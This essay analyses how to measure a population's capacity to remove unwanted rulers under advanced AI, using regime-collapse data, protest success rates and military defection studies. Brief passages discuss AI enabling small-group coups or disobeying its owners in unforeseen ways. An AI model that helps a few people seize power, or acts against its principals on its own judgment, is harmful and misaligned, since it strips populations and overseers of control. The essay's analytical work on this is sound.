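# Measuring whether a society can still remove bad rulers under advanced AI

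## What the capacity to remove a ruler is and why AI may change it

Removal capacity is the chance that a population could get rid of a ruler whom most of it wants gone, whether or not it is trying to. Elections are the familiar means. Where rulers have rigged or cancelled elections, some have still fallen because soldiers refused orders, officials leaked or stalled, workers struck, or crowds grew too large to clear. The philosopher Karl Popper, in *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine Der Spiegel, divided states into only two forms, according to whether their people can get rid of a government without bloodshed. Removal capacity, by contrast, comes in degrees and includes removals that involve bloodshed.

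Advanced AI can affect a society's capacity to remove its rulers. Governments can use it to find opponents sooner, and may come to use it in place of the soldiers, clerks and workers whose refusal to cooperate has brought rulers down. Citizens can use AI too, so whether rulers will become harder to remove on balance is an open question. Answering it for a particular country requires a way to measure this capacity.

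### Why quiet is weak evidence

Removal capacity is a disposition, so a society can have it without using it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Imagine two countries, Norvia and Sudria, where the same president has held office for fifteen years without a large protest, a general strike or a mutiny. Most Norvians like their president. If they stopped, newspapers would report it, the opposition could fill the main square, and the army would stay in barracks. Most Sudrians want their president gone, but everyone who has tried to organise has gone to prison within a week. The rest hide their opposition by praising the president in public, which social scientists call preference falsification, and they assume that their neighbours' praise is sincere. An analyst who counted protests, strikes and mutinies would record zero for both countries and miss the difference between them.

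Waiting for removals to happen does not solve the problem. Leaving aside rulers who fall for unrelated reasons, the chance of a removal in a given decade is a product of two things:

$$P(\text{removal}) = P(\text{most want the ruler gone}) \times P(\text{removal} \mid \text{most want the ruler gone})$$

The last term is removal capacity (the bar means "given that"). Suppose Norvia has a 10% chance that most people come to want the ruler gone and a removal capacity of 80%, while Sudria has an 80% chance and a removal capacity of 10%. Both countries then have an 8% chance of a removal in the decade, though Norvia's removal capacity is eight times Sudria's.

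Norvia may even be calm because its people can remove their rulers. Popper argued that a government which the people can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, and loses that incentive once it knows it is hard to oust. The capacity to remove a ruler can therefore have much of its effect without being used. Calm can also make a weak ruler look secure. The political theorist Arendt (1969) observed in *Reflections on Violence* that "utterly impotent regimes" have survived for long periods because nobody tested their strength. Sudria's president might lead one of these, and fall at the first serious challenge.

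The success rate of uprisings is also a poor guide, because it leaves out attempts that never start. People who want a ruler gone have to mount an attempt, and it has to succeed. Preventive repression, such as arresting organisers or closing squares before a protest, keeps attempts from starting, while suppression, meaning force or arrests against dissent that has already appeared, makes them fail. If new surveillance prevented nine in ten attempts and left the odds of the remaining one unchanged, removal capacity would fall by about nine-tenths while the success rate stayed the same.

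### Removing a ruler, ending a regime, gaining democracy, seizing power

A regime can outlast its ruler. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leader and policy. When assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. The protests that drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979 ended the regime, but another autocracy replaced it. In Tunisia, after Zine Ben Ali fled in 2011, members of the old elite helped move the country toward democracy. Tunisia's path is less common, since Geddes, Wright and Frantz find that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to democracy.

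Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every change of leader as a change of regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%, while recording the end of a regime only when democracy follows overestimates their survival by 100%.

Venezuela is a current example of a ruler's removal that has not so far brought democracy. *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that the United States captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and that Delcy Rodríguez, then vice-president, became acting president on a 180-day mandate. In September, *Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté, 2026) reported that Washington still considered the country not ready for a democratic vote. *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (Martinez, 2026) reported that there was still no date for one on December 3. Whether the regime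 ended is debatable, since the new president came from the old leadership while a foreign government gained a large say over what happens next. Because outsiders removed Maduro, the episode provides almost no evidence about whether Venezuelans could have done it themselves.

A small group seizing power is another distinct event. It may remove a ruler, as in a coup, or leave the ruler in place, as when a sitting president and a few aides shut everyone else out. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), which models what happens when an autocrat takes office, defines democratic failure as the erosion of the constraints that make executive action "contestable and reversible". Elections may formally continue after either a seizure of power or a failure of this kind, so an assessor who checks only whether a country holds elections can miss the loss of removal capacity.

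### Which rulers count as bad

For measurement, a bad ruler is one whom a clear majority would remove if it were safe to do so. The majority must be clear because if only 51% of the country opposes a ruler, voters may change their minds by next month. The definition includes safety because in countries like Sudria, what people say in public doesn't show what they want. With this definition, the assessor doesn't have to judge a ruler's policies.

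The definition also leaves things out, most seriously the popular ruler who persecutes a minority. Arendt warned that majority rule without a constitution can crush the rights of minorities and stifle dissent without any violence. Such a ruler is not bad by this definition, so a country could score high on removal capacity while the persecution continued. The definition also relies on people's wishes even where propaganda has shaped them, and it does not consider who replaces the ruler. Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* raises this last problem with Popper's criterion, which does not help when people remove the rulers who believe in democracy.

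One could instead judge rulers by how they gained and use power. Anthropic takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Its tests of legitimacy are whether the process was fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can check the ruler's power, and whether the ruler acts openly. A popular president who ignores the courts fails these tests but passes the majority test. The majority test suits the narrower purpose here, which is to learn whether people could remove a ruler they wanted gone, though minority rights need a separate measure.

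### The cooperation argument

The main reason to expect AI to reduce removal capacity is an argument about who does a ruler's work. It runs as follows.

1. A ruler needs other people. Some fight and police, some administer, some keep the economy running, and most pay taxes. The people whose obedience a given act of government or repression needs are its required cooperators.
2. Required cooperators can withhold their help. Soldiers can stay in barracks, clerks can lose files, dockers can strike.
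3. When enough of them do so together, the act fails, and sometimes the ruler falls. Rulers who know this hold back.
4. AI can do some of the cooperators' work, so that their refusal costs the ruler little. It can also watch the people who still do the work, so that the ruler can find and punish waverers before refusal spreads.
5. To that extent removal capacity falls, even if nobody changes a law or cancels a vote.

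Arendt made the classic version of the historical part of this argument. She wrote that governments have always outgunned their people so heavily that better weapons hardly matter. Whether the army and police obey matters more, and once they stop, the arms can change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. She saw one development that could overturn this, "robot soldiers", which might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. Anthropic now makes the same point about officials and ordinary citizens as well as soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that AI could help a state shut down unrest before it builds any pressure.

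However, a ruler who needs some people does not necessarily need most people. Arendt's example is slavery, in which the masters were always outnumbered but ruled through their solidarity with one another. Even without AI, the majority may already be unable to remove a president whose guards all come from one favoured ethnic group. Mass refusal is also not always enough. In France in 1968, on Arendt's account, the political system collapsed but no revolution followed, because nobody was ready to take over. The argument is therefore a reason to expect the capacity to remove a ruler to fall, but how far it falls depends on how much of it rested on refusal.

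Replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs is the more drastic of AI's two effects, but it is probably never complete. Roger Berkowitz of the Hannah Arendt Center points out in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) that somebody must build, program and maintain drones, so a tyrant still depends on others. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can. If he is right, fewer people could refuse to cooperate, and those who remain would be less inclined to refuse.

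AI can help rulers monitor the people whose cooperation they need, and everyone else, even without robots. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) describes security forces using AI to sift messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could by hand, at a cost that poorer states can increasingly afford. It reports that the average country's score for digital repression, meaning the use of the internet, social media, surveillance technology or AI against opponents, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Feldstein and Joshi regard AI as undoubtedly a big factor in the rise. The score alone cannot establish this, because it also covers internet shutdowns and censorship. Nor does a rise in repression by itself show that societies have become less able to remove their rulers.

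The assessment should also include democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government. It found that the features that help authoritarian control, such as pooling large amounts of data and leaving gaps in oversight, do not correspond neatly to regime type or depend on especially accurate or advanced AI.

### How AI could make rulers easier to remove

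The ruled also have access to at least some of these tools. They can use AI to organise, search leaked documents for evidence of corruption, and get around censors. Feldstein and Joshi point to Hungary, where exposure of state corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters unseat a powerful incumbent, and to Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters used smartphones and social media to force leaders from office. These recent cases are better evidence that phones and social media can help people remove rulers than that AI can, and none comes from a country with surveillance as dense as China's.

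*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the more radical claim that AI will make the authoritarian states that rely on it less secure in the longer term, because autonomous systems will develop in ways their owners can neither predict nor punish, and because automation will leave a growing number of citizens redundant and disaffected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the opposite view on loyalty, arguing that rulers would find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones, so regimes could last an extremely long time. The disagreement is over whether engineers can build systems that keep doing what a ruler wants for years, in situations nobody foresaw.

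Even if they cannot, the population does not automatically gain, because a machine that disobeys the president would not necessarily obey the public. Making workers redundant may also raise the chance that most people want a ruler removed, since they have more reason to, but lower the chance that they get a removal, since they have no labour left to withdraw.

AI might also refuse on principle to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic, and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have needed. A ruler who had replaced people with AI would then need the AI's cooperation instead. This would work only if the AI's training holds and the ruler has no more obedient system to turn to. The web edition of *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and that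 some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit it.

### The cost of removal that is too easy

Making rulers easier to remove is not always better, because a ruler whom a few generals can topple has to please those generals. An essay in Fortune (2026) uses this to explain why opening up an economy has sometimes made autocracies more violent. In its account, reform threatens party and military insiders, and where those insiders are strong, a dictator who loses their support risks a coup. How a ruler leaves also seems to affect what follows. In preliminary evidence from Geddes and colleagues, dictatorships that ended by force or in violence were less likely to give way to democracy. That may be partly because dictators who leave only by force tend to rule countries where democracy already had the poorest prospects.

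Constant turnover does harm even when soldiers play no part in it. Governments that expect to last only a few months have little reason to start anything whose benefits would take ten years to appear. Popper complained that under proportional representation a small party can bring down a government without a new election, and that voters under shifting coalitions stop holding anyone responsible. He replaced popular sovereignty with a "majority power of dismissal", which is close to what is worth measuring here.

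A measure should therefore estimate two probabilities. The chance of removal should be high when a clear majority wants the ruler gone, and low when only a small group does. Counting how often rulers fall mixes the two. AI could lower the first probability and raise the second. The same automation that lets a ruler do without most people's cooperation might also give a few people forces that obey only them, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns.

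### The four removal channels

A removal channel is one route by which rulers lose power. There are four to examine:

- defection, in which soldiers, police officers or ruling insiders refuse to support the ruler or change sides;
- official refusal and leaks, in which administrators delay, disobey or expose;
- elections and economic withdrawal, in which people withhold votes, labour or taxes;
- mass protest.

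The four are not independent, so an assessor cannot simply add up their scores. A crowd in the square matters largely because it forces soldiers to decide whether to shoot, and a leak may matter because it brings out the crowd.

The analysis starts with the record since 1946, which supplies base rates for how often rulers fall and by which route, before anything is known about the particular country. Each channel must then be examined separately, because AI that can replace a censor may not be able to replace a taxpayer. Studies of digital repression come next, to check whether the predicted losses have appeared, followed by the problem of Sudria, where the dissent that matters is hidden or never starts. Indicators can be chosen sensibly only after these steps. Outcome indicators count removals and attempts that have already happened. Leading indicators should move before the frequency of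 removals does, which can be tested on past cases whose outcomes are known.

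## Counting how rulers have been removed since 1946

A count of removals depends on whether it tracks leaders or regimes, because only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies between the Second World War and 2010 also brought down the regime. The count also depends on which countries it includes and how it classifies removals that involved several methods at once.

### Leaders, regimes and campaigns

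Counting leader exits comes closest to measuring a society's capacity to remove its rulers. The standard source is Archigos, in which the political scientists Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza recorded when each country's leader entered and left office, and whether exile, prison or death followed. In its data, autocrats last about seven years on average before someone ousts them. But a count of exits includes very different kinds of departure. It rises by one when a general pushes out another from the same junta, even if the public had no part in it.

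Geddes and colleagues instead count regimes, and find 280 between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Under their rules, an autocratic regime begins when someone takes power without a reasonably fair election, when an elected government restricts later competition, or when the army bans popular parties or dictates important policies. It ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when force or a popular uprising installs a group with different rules, or when the ruling group itself changes who may lead. This excludes reshuffles at the top, but it also misses cases where a hated president falls and the party stays in power.

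The gap between the rate at which leaders fall and the rate at which regimes fall depends on the kind of autocracy. In military dictatorships, 16% to 20% of leaders and about 13% of regimes fall each year. In monarchies, about 5% of leaders and 2% of regimes do. Under personalist rule, where one man controls policy and appointments, the two rates are close because the regime seldom outlasts him. An assessor comparing a military dictatorship with a monarchy should therefore check which rate a source reports.

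Neither kind of data shows how often people tried and failed. To measure that, researchers use the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes data (NAVCO), which Erica Chenoweth of Harvard helped to create. It mainly records "maximalist" campaigns, which seek to remove a national leadership, expel an occupier or secede. Some of these target elected governments or foreign armies, so a NAVCO success is not always the fall of an autocrat. NAVCO also cannot include campaigns that police stopped before they began.

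### Which countries count

The regime data separate autocracies from democracies, provisional governments, foreign occupations and countries with no central government, so a civil war without a functioning state is not counted as a durable dictatorship. The line between autocracy and democracy is harder to draw. The updated data classify Botswana and Namibia as autocracies, although the watchdog Freedom House rates both as free. Botswana's ruling party lost the 2024 election and left office after 58 years, which was the fall of an autocracy by election under the regime data's rules but an ordinary change of government under Freedom House's rating.

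Both classifications are defensible, because nobody can tell whether a party that has never lost an election would leave office until it loses one. When measuring removal capacity, it is safer to keep such countries in the sample and report results with and without them.

### Events that fit several labels

In October 2025, after weeks of protest in Madagascar, an army unit sided with the crowd, President Andry Rajoelina fled, and the unit's colonel took over the presidency. One could call that a protest, a defection or a coup, and such mixtures are common. Marianne Dahl of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) says many protests succeed because the military changes sides, citing Romania and East Germany in 1989 and Egypt and Tunisia in 2011.

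Geddes and colleagues assign each collapse one mode: election loss, coup, uprising, insurgency, invasion, or rule changes by insiders. Single labels keep the shares adding up to 100%, but they hide how the channels depend on one another. Protest, for example, can influence what a ruler does. A policy brief from V-Dem, a democracy-measurement project, describes how mass mobilisation may bring about a democratising transition or provoke an incumbent into a "self-coup", seizing extra powers while in office. A coder looking only at the last step would record both as decisions by insiders.

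A better record for this purpose would separately list whether a mass campaign was under way, what made the ruler leave, and who took over. For Madagascar, it would show that there was a mass campaign, that the ruler left because the army changed sides, and that a colonel took over. If every successful uprising in a country's past needed soldiers to change sides, anything that stops them from doing so also stops protest from removing rulers, and a column headed "protest" would not show this.

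### Fewer coups, about as many uprisings

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extended the regime data to 2017 and compared how regimes fell before and after the turn of the century. In the later period, elections and protest were tied as the most common ways for a dictatorship to end. The yearly rates in the table are derived from the paper's shares. The figure of 41 excludes regimes that foreign armies toppled.

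| | 1946–2000 | 2001–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes that fell | 198 | 41 |
| Share that fell to coups | about a third | about 9% |
| Falls to coups per year | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Share that fell to protest | 16% | 23% |
| Falls to protest per year | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Frantz and colleagues conclude that protest is now the primary threat to dictators, and add that several of the elections, such as Guinea's in 2010, took place amid mass protest. This is fair as a ranking, but uprisings toppled about 0.6 regimes a year in both periods. Their share grew because coups nearly vanished. The drop in the coup share is far too large to be due to chance. The rise in the protest share is based on nine or ten regimes, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about three times in ten.

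Insiders account for a much larger share of removals in data on leaders than in data on regimes. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%, and popular uprisings removed 32, or 11%. The insider share is double the coup share in the regime data, partly because many palace coups leave the regime in place and partly because Svolik excluded leaders who left constitutionally, for instance by losing an election.

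Svolik's figure is good evidence of whom autocrats have had to fear, but it is a poor measure of a society's ability to remove bad rulers because it includes rulers whom only a few officers wanted gone. The fall in coups after 2000 is also ambiguous, because rulers became safer from their own officers while crowds brought down about as many as before.

The 9% is also an unreliable base rate for today. Since 2020, soldiers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among other countries. Some of these coups ousted elected governments, so a count of fallen autocracies leaves them out.

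### How often campaigns succeed

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counted 628 maximalist campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 were overwhelmingly nonviolent. A campaign is usually defined as successful if it overthrows the government or wins independence within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Another 16% of the nonviolent campaigns and 12% of the violent ones had limited success. PRIO's *Unarmed Protests Force Leaders from Power Twice as Often as Violent Uprisings* reports a similar pattern in data on leaders. Chenoweth reports that the nonviolent advantage remains after allowing for regime type, repression and military strength. These controls matter because organisers might choose peaceful methods mainly where the ruler is already weak, which would exaggerate the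 effect of nonviolence.

Campaigns have since succeeded less often. Nonviolent campaigns won more than 40% of the time from the 1960s to about 2010, and 65% of the time in the 1990s. After 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones won. Researchers differ on when the decline began. Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns* finds a decline since 2001 in data on 389 movements, while *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, from IGCC, a University of California institute on conflict, dates it to around 2012.

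The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a Harvard page, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. This is bleaker than Chenoweth's figure of one third, most likely because these movements were demanding democracy, and a movement can drive out a president without achieving that.

A lower success rate need not mean fewer removals, because people started many more nonviolent campaigns in 2010–2019 (96) than in the decade before (60). If half of the 60 and a third of the 96 had succeeded, the totals would be 30 and 32. Phones and social media may have made it easy to launch weak campaigns that would never have started in 1990, which would lower the success rate without making any ruler safer.

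The most careful recent test is *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026), which covers only autocracies between 1900 and 2019 and lets the effect of mass mobilisation vary over the years. Two of the team, Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl, summarise the results in allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026). Before 1980, mobilisation made rulers more likely to fall but did not make democracy more likely. From the early 1980s until about 2011, it made both more likely. From then until 2019, the team found no systematic link with either. The late decline would shrink substantially only if around ten of the failed campaigns after 2010 had instead led to democracy.

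This result can be consistent with Frantz and colleagues' finding that protest is the leading threat, because the two teams measure different things. Frantz and colleagues take regimes that fell and calculate how many fell to protest. Dahl et al. compare autocracies that faced mass mobilisation with those that did not. When campaigns multiply and most fail, protest can account for a large share of falls even as any given protest becomes less dangerous to the ruler. Few regimes of any kind fell after 2011, so Dahl et al. could also have missed a real but weaker effect.

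Researchers have not settled why campaigns became less effective. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the campaigns themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation. Rudolfsen and Dahl tested campaign size, the diversity of participants, leadership, state repression and location, and found that none of these changed in step with effectiveness, though they call their measures relatively crude. Neither account gives much reason to blame AI. Every estimate puts the start of the decline no later than about 2012, before governments had anything like the AI they have now.

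*Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (Race Maksimovic and Raqib 2026) argues that judging a campaign by whether one leader fell in one cycle of protest hides real gains. This seems right as a criticism of how activists assess their work, and the one-year window could miss a movement that loses in one round and wins three years later. But gains short of removing the leader don't measure removal capacity, so the fix here is to lengthen the window and keep the ruler's departure as the test.

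The campaign data are also slow to arrive. According to Ash Center's *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Tenth Session)*, the latest NAVCO version covers 627 mobilisations up to 2021. That is one fewer than Chenoweth had counted up to 2019, so the versions evidently include slightly different cases. Combining them would not produce a reliable trend.

### What followed a fall

More than half of the autocratic regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy. Geddes and colleagues find that fewer than one in five regimes that ended by coercion (coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions) led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. The kind of ruler probably explains part of the gap, since juntas tend to negotiate their exit while personalist dictators tend to cling to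 power.

Autocracies that collapsed after the Cold War were more likely to become democracies. From 1990 to 2010, about two in three dominant-party regimes that collapsed gave way to democracy, as did about half of personalist regimes. Monarchies are few, but of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended after 1945, only Nepal became a democracy. IGCC notes that most victorious rebels turn authoritarian and warns that Syria's new government may do so.

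A ruler's fate after losing power also affects removal capacity, because a ruler who expects prison has more reason to fight. Of personalist dictators who lost power, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. When a dominant-party regime fell, its leader avoided all three outcomes 80% of the time if democracy followed and 36% of the time if a new autocracy did. For personalist rulers the figures were 36% and 16%, which helps explain why more than 80% of their regimes ended by coercion.

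### Do autocracies now last 25 years?

Frantz and colleagues write that the typical dictatorship governed for about a decade between 1946 and 2000, but that the figure has risen to almost 25 years since 2000. If so, societies' ability to remove dictators may have fallen by more than half before AI had much effect on it.

Their own chart, which gives start and end years for 89 regimes in power at some point between 2000 and 2017, suggests otherwise. The 36 that fell had lasted a median of 10.5 years, about a decade, as before. The 53 still in power had a median age of 31 years in 2017. Pooling both groups gives a median of 26, close to the published "almost 25 years", so that figure probably mixes the full durations of fallen regimes with the ages of surviving ones. This inflates the result, because many short-lived regimes had already fallen by 2000 and those still in power were disproportionately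 durable.

Completed spells err in the other direction, since they leave out every regime still in power. The yearly risk of collapse avoids both problems. Frantz and colleagues put it at 3.8% for 2001–2017. The risk for the earlier period can be estimated from the original data, which cover 4,587 country-years. Subtracting some 600 for 2001–2010 leaves about 4,000, and 198 collapses in 4,000 country-years is about 5% a year. If the risk is constant, regimes last an average of 20 years at 5% and 26 years at 3.8%. Autocracies may well have become more durable, but by about a third rather than two and a half times. Even the smaller change is uncertain, because a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

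### How long a real change would take to show

Suppose that AI did make rulers much harder to remove, so much so that the number of collapses halved. The 41 collapses in 17 years come to 2.41 a year, and half of that is 1.21. The conventional standard is an 80% chance of detecting the change (the "power" of the test) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If collapses happen independently of one another, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the number of years needed is approximately

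$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\lambda_0}+0.84\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{2.41}+0.84\sqrt{1.21}}{2.41-1.21}\right)^2\approx 11$$

Here λ₀ is the old rate and λ₁ is the new one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If the rate had halved at the start of 2025, an analyst counting collapses could expect to notice the change in about 2036.

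Eleven years is optimistic because the formula assumes the old rate is known exactly, when it is an estimate from 41 events. Allowing for that uncertainty doubles the wait to about 22 years. Collapses also come in waves, as in 1989 and 2011, which makes the yearly numbers noisier than the formula assumes. For protest alone, at 0.6 removals a year, detecting a halving would take more than 40 years even with a perfectly known baseline. A detected halving would still need an explanation, since the fall in coups after 2000 shows that the total can drop for reasons unrelated to the population's ability to act. The same scarcity of events limits studies of whether digital repression prolongs regimes.

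Counting removals cannot give timely warning about a single country. An autocracy with an average 3.8% yearly risk of collapse has about an even chance of surviving 17 years. It would have to survive for nearly 80 before its survival alone suggested, at the 5% level, that its risk was below average. The person assessing Sudria cannot wait that long, and by the time worldwide totals had moved, it might be too late to reverse the change. Outcome indicators can still supply base rates and past cases for testing other measures, but a warning has to come from leading indicators, such as whether soldiers can still refuse an order without a machine taking their place.

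## Whether soldiers, police and ruling insiders can still defect

Some defectors plot in secret and seize power themselves. Others refuse to fire on a crowd or stay in their barracks, letting the crowd force the ruler out. Refusing to fire matters more for removal capacity because it generally requires a public that wants the ruler gone, whereas a coup can succeed with very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, according to figures cited in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. Forces that small can succeed only if the rest of the army does not intervene.

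AI could weaken this channel by watching insiders or by replacing them, and a country can suffer either effect without the other.

### What a soldier weighs

Suppose a conscript in Sudria, where most people want the president gone, is ordered to fire on a crowd. He may go to prison if he refuses, but he may kill someone he knows if he obeys. His sergeant has the same worries and a pension to lose, and his general may own a share of the port. Each of them also has to guess what the others will do, because a man who refuses alone faces a court martial but probably won't if his whole battalion refuses with him.

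Even an accurate survey of soldiers' private views would be a poor forecast of what they will do, because a soldier's decision to refuse an order can depend on how many others have already refused. Suppose that in a unit of 100, one soldier would refuse even if nobody else did, another would refuse once one had, a third once two had, and so on. The first refusal then sets off all the others. But if the commander happens to transfer the soldier who needed only one example, refusals stop at one, even though the remaining soldiers' views haven't changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain riots.

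Nepstad, in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, lists ten factors that help or hinder mutiny and identifies two as especially influential: whether troops get economic or political benefits from the regime, and whether they think it is fragile. Nepstad links this perception of fragility to how foreign governments respond to the conflict. Even a badly paid soldier may have good reason to obey if he expects the regime to survive and punish him for disobeying.

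### When armies shoot, stand aside or switch sides

In the Arab uprisings of 2011, soldiers responded in all the main ways within a few months. Barany's *Comparing the Arab Revolts* covers the six countries with significant bloodshed. Soldiers backed the revolt in Tunisia and Egypt, split in Libya and Yemen, and fired on demonstrators in Syria and Bahrain. Barany thinks these choices largely explain why the revolutions ended so differently.

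A larger comparison, *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer 2018), covers forty "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014, in which a dictator faced nonviolent mass protest and the army's response could decide the outcome. It starts from the NAVCO campaign data and keeps protests that were mainly nonviolent, involved at least 1,000 people and demanded a change of regime or of its basic institutions. It drops any that had not met at least medium-scale repression, on the assumption that the police must first have tried and failed to stop the protest. It concludes that the type of regime and the army's own record of human rights abuses explain much of whether the army shoots or defects. That record would matter if officers who had committed abuses expected a new government to put them on trial.

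The selection rule limits what we can learn about AI from the forty cases. If better surveillance lets the police stop protests before the army has to decide whether to defect, those protests never enter the sample. The share of armies that defect could then stay the same while the number of opportunities to defect fell towards zero.

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer studied Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989. Their paper *The "dictator's endgame"* finds that generals defend a dictator when their safety and income depend on his staying in office. GIGA, a German research institute, adds in its summary of the project that dictators fell when they could not credibly promise the generals money and political rewards, or threaten them with severe enough punishment for defecting. An ageing president with an empty treasury, for example, cannot convincingly do either.

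Three cases can show how this works but not how often. Treating the generals as the ones who decide is also a problem, because some of what looks like a calculation of their own interests may reflect what they believe about conscripts. A general who suspects that his men will not fire has a strong reason to abandon the ruler before giving the order, since an order that nobody obeys ends his career too. Machines that fire reliably would remove that reason to defect, even if every general remained human.

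An army's record of coups is a bad guide to whether it will side with a crowd. *Political militaries in popular uprisings* argues that armies which help decide who holds power intervene more often in ordinary times but are less likely to defect during mass uprisings. Such an army has a stake in the system the crowd wants to end. If a country has had four coups, an analyst might expect its soldiers to restrain a hated ruler, but that history may instead make them more likely to stay loyal during an uprising.

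Barany (2013), in *Armies and Revolutions*, thinks an analyst who knows enough about the army, the state, the society and the outside world can make "a highly educated guess" about how the generals will respond to a revolution. That seems right for extreme cases, such as a guard drawn entirely from the ruler's clan, but doubtful for less extreme ones. Forty endgames are too few to separate the effects of ten factors, and whether a cascade of defections occurs can depend on one soldier's transfer.

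An army that defects does not necessarily hand over power. Egypt's soldiers abandoned Mubarak in 2011 and overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. Neu (2018), who studies what happens after armies change sides, still thinks activists should seek defections, but warns that the army may end up controlling the transition.

### How rulers keep their forces loyal

Rulers have long guarded against this danger. Some divide the armed forces so that the parts watch each other, for example by giving a presidential guard its own tanks and commander. Some recruit from a group that has a lot to lose if the ruler falls. Syria under the Assads filled key commands with Alawites, and Bahrain's Sunni monarchy relies on mostly Sunni forces in a country with a Shia majority. Others hire foreigners. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, cites the Byzantine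 emperors, who had the Varangian Guard, and Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who paid Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts.

Rulers also purge their armies. Stalin's terror of 1937–38 killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals, and the remaining army performed badly against Finland in 1939. Gunitsky describes this as a trade-off between loyalty and competence, because the generals who win wars are also best placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to promote people who are bad at both.

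Coup prevention has a mixed effect on uprisings. Governments that go to great lengths to keep the army loyal can expect more defections during mass protests. According to Neu, this is because armies are more likely to defect when a dictator has damaged their ability to do their job, for instance by promoting cronies and dividing the ranks. But forces under a dictator's personal control are also more likely to repress protest, and major nonviolent campaigns are less likely to start against dictators who have such control.

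These findings are consistent if they describe different units. The neglected regular army has little reason to fight for the ruler, while the pampered guard has strong reason to. In Libya in 2011, much of the army in the east joined the rebels, but brigades led by Muammar Gaddafi's sons kept fighting for him. The loyalty of the unit the ruler would send to put down protests in the capital therefore matters more to an assessor than the average loyalty of the armed forces.

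### AI that watches insiders

Plotters have to recruit others before they can act, and an officer takes a risk each time he sounds out a colleague. If each of ten such conversations has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the plot has about a 60% chance of staying secret through all ten. If the risk per conversation is 20%, that chance falls to about 11%. AI that searches messages, detects who has begun meeting whom and compares officers' spending with their salaries could therefore stop most plots even if it missed most conversations. Even ineffective surveillance might deter officers from plotting if they believed it worked.

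Gunitsky, summarising an argument he made with the security specialist Bruce Schneier in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that such a system also operates without human informants, who have interests of their own. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (United States Institute of Peace, 2021) had already named fewer chances to prompt defections among regime loyalists as one of the two main problems digital technology creates for nonviolent movements.

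The usual objection is false alarms. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that when real threats are rare, even a very accurate system flags mostly innocent people. A system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people to find ten threats will falsely flag thousands. The regime then needs staff to check each alert, or it makes enemies by acting on all of them.

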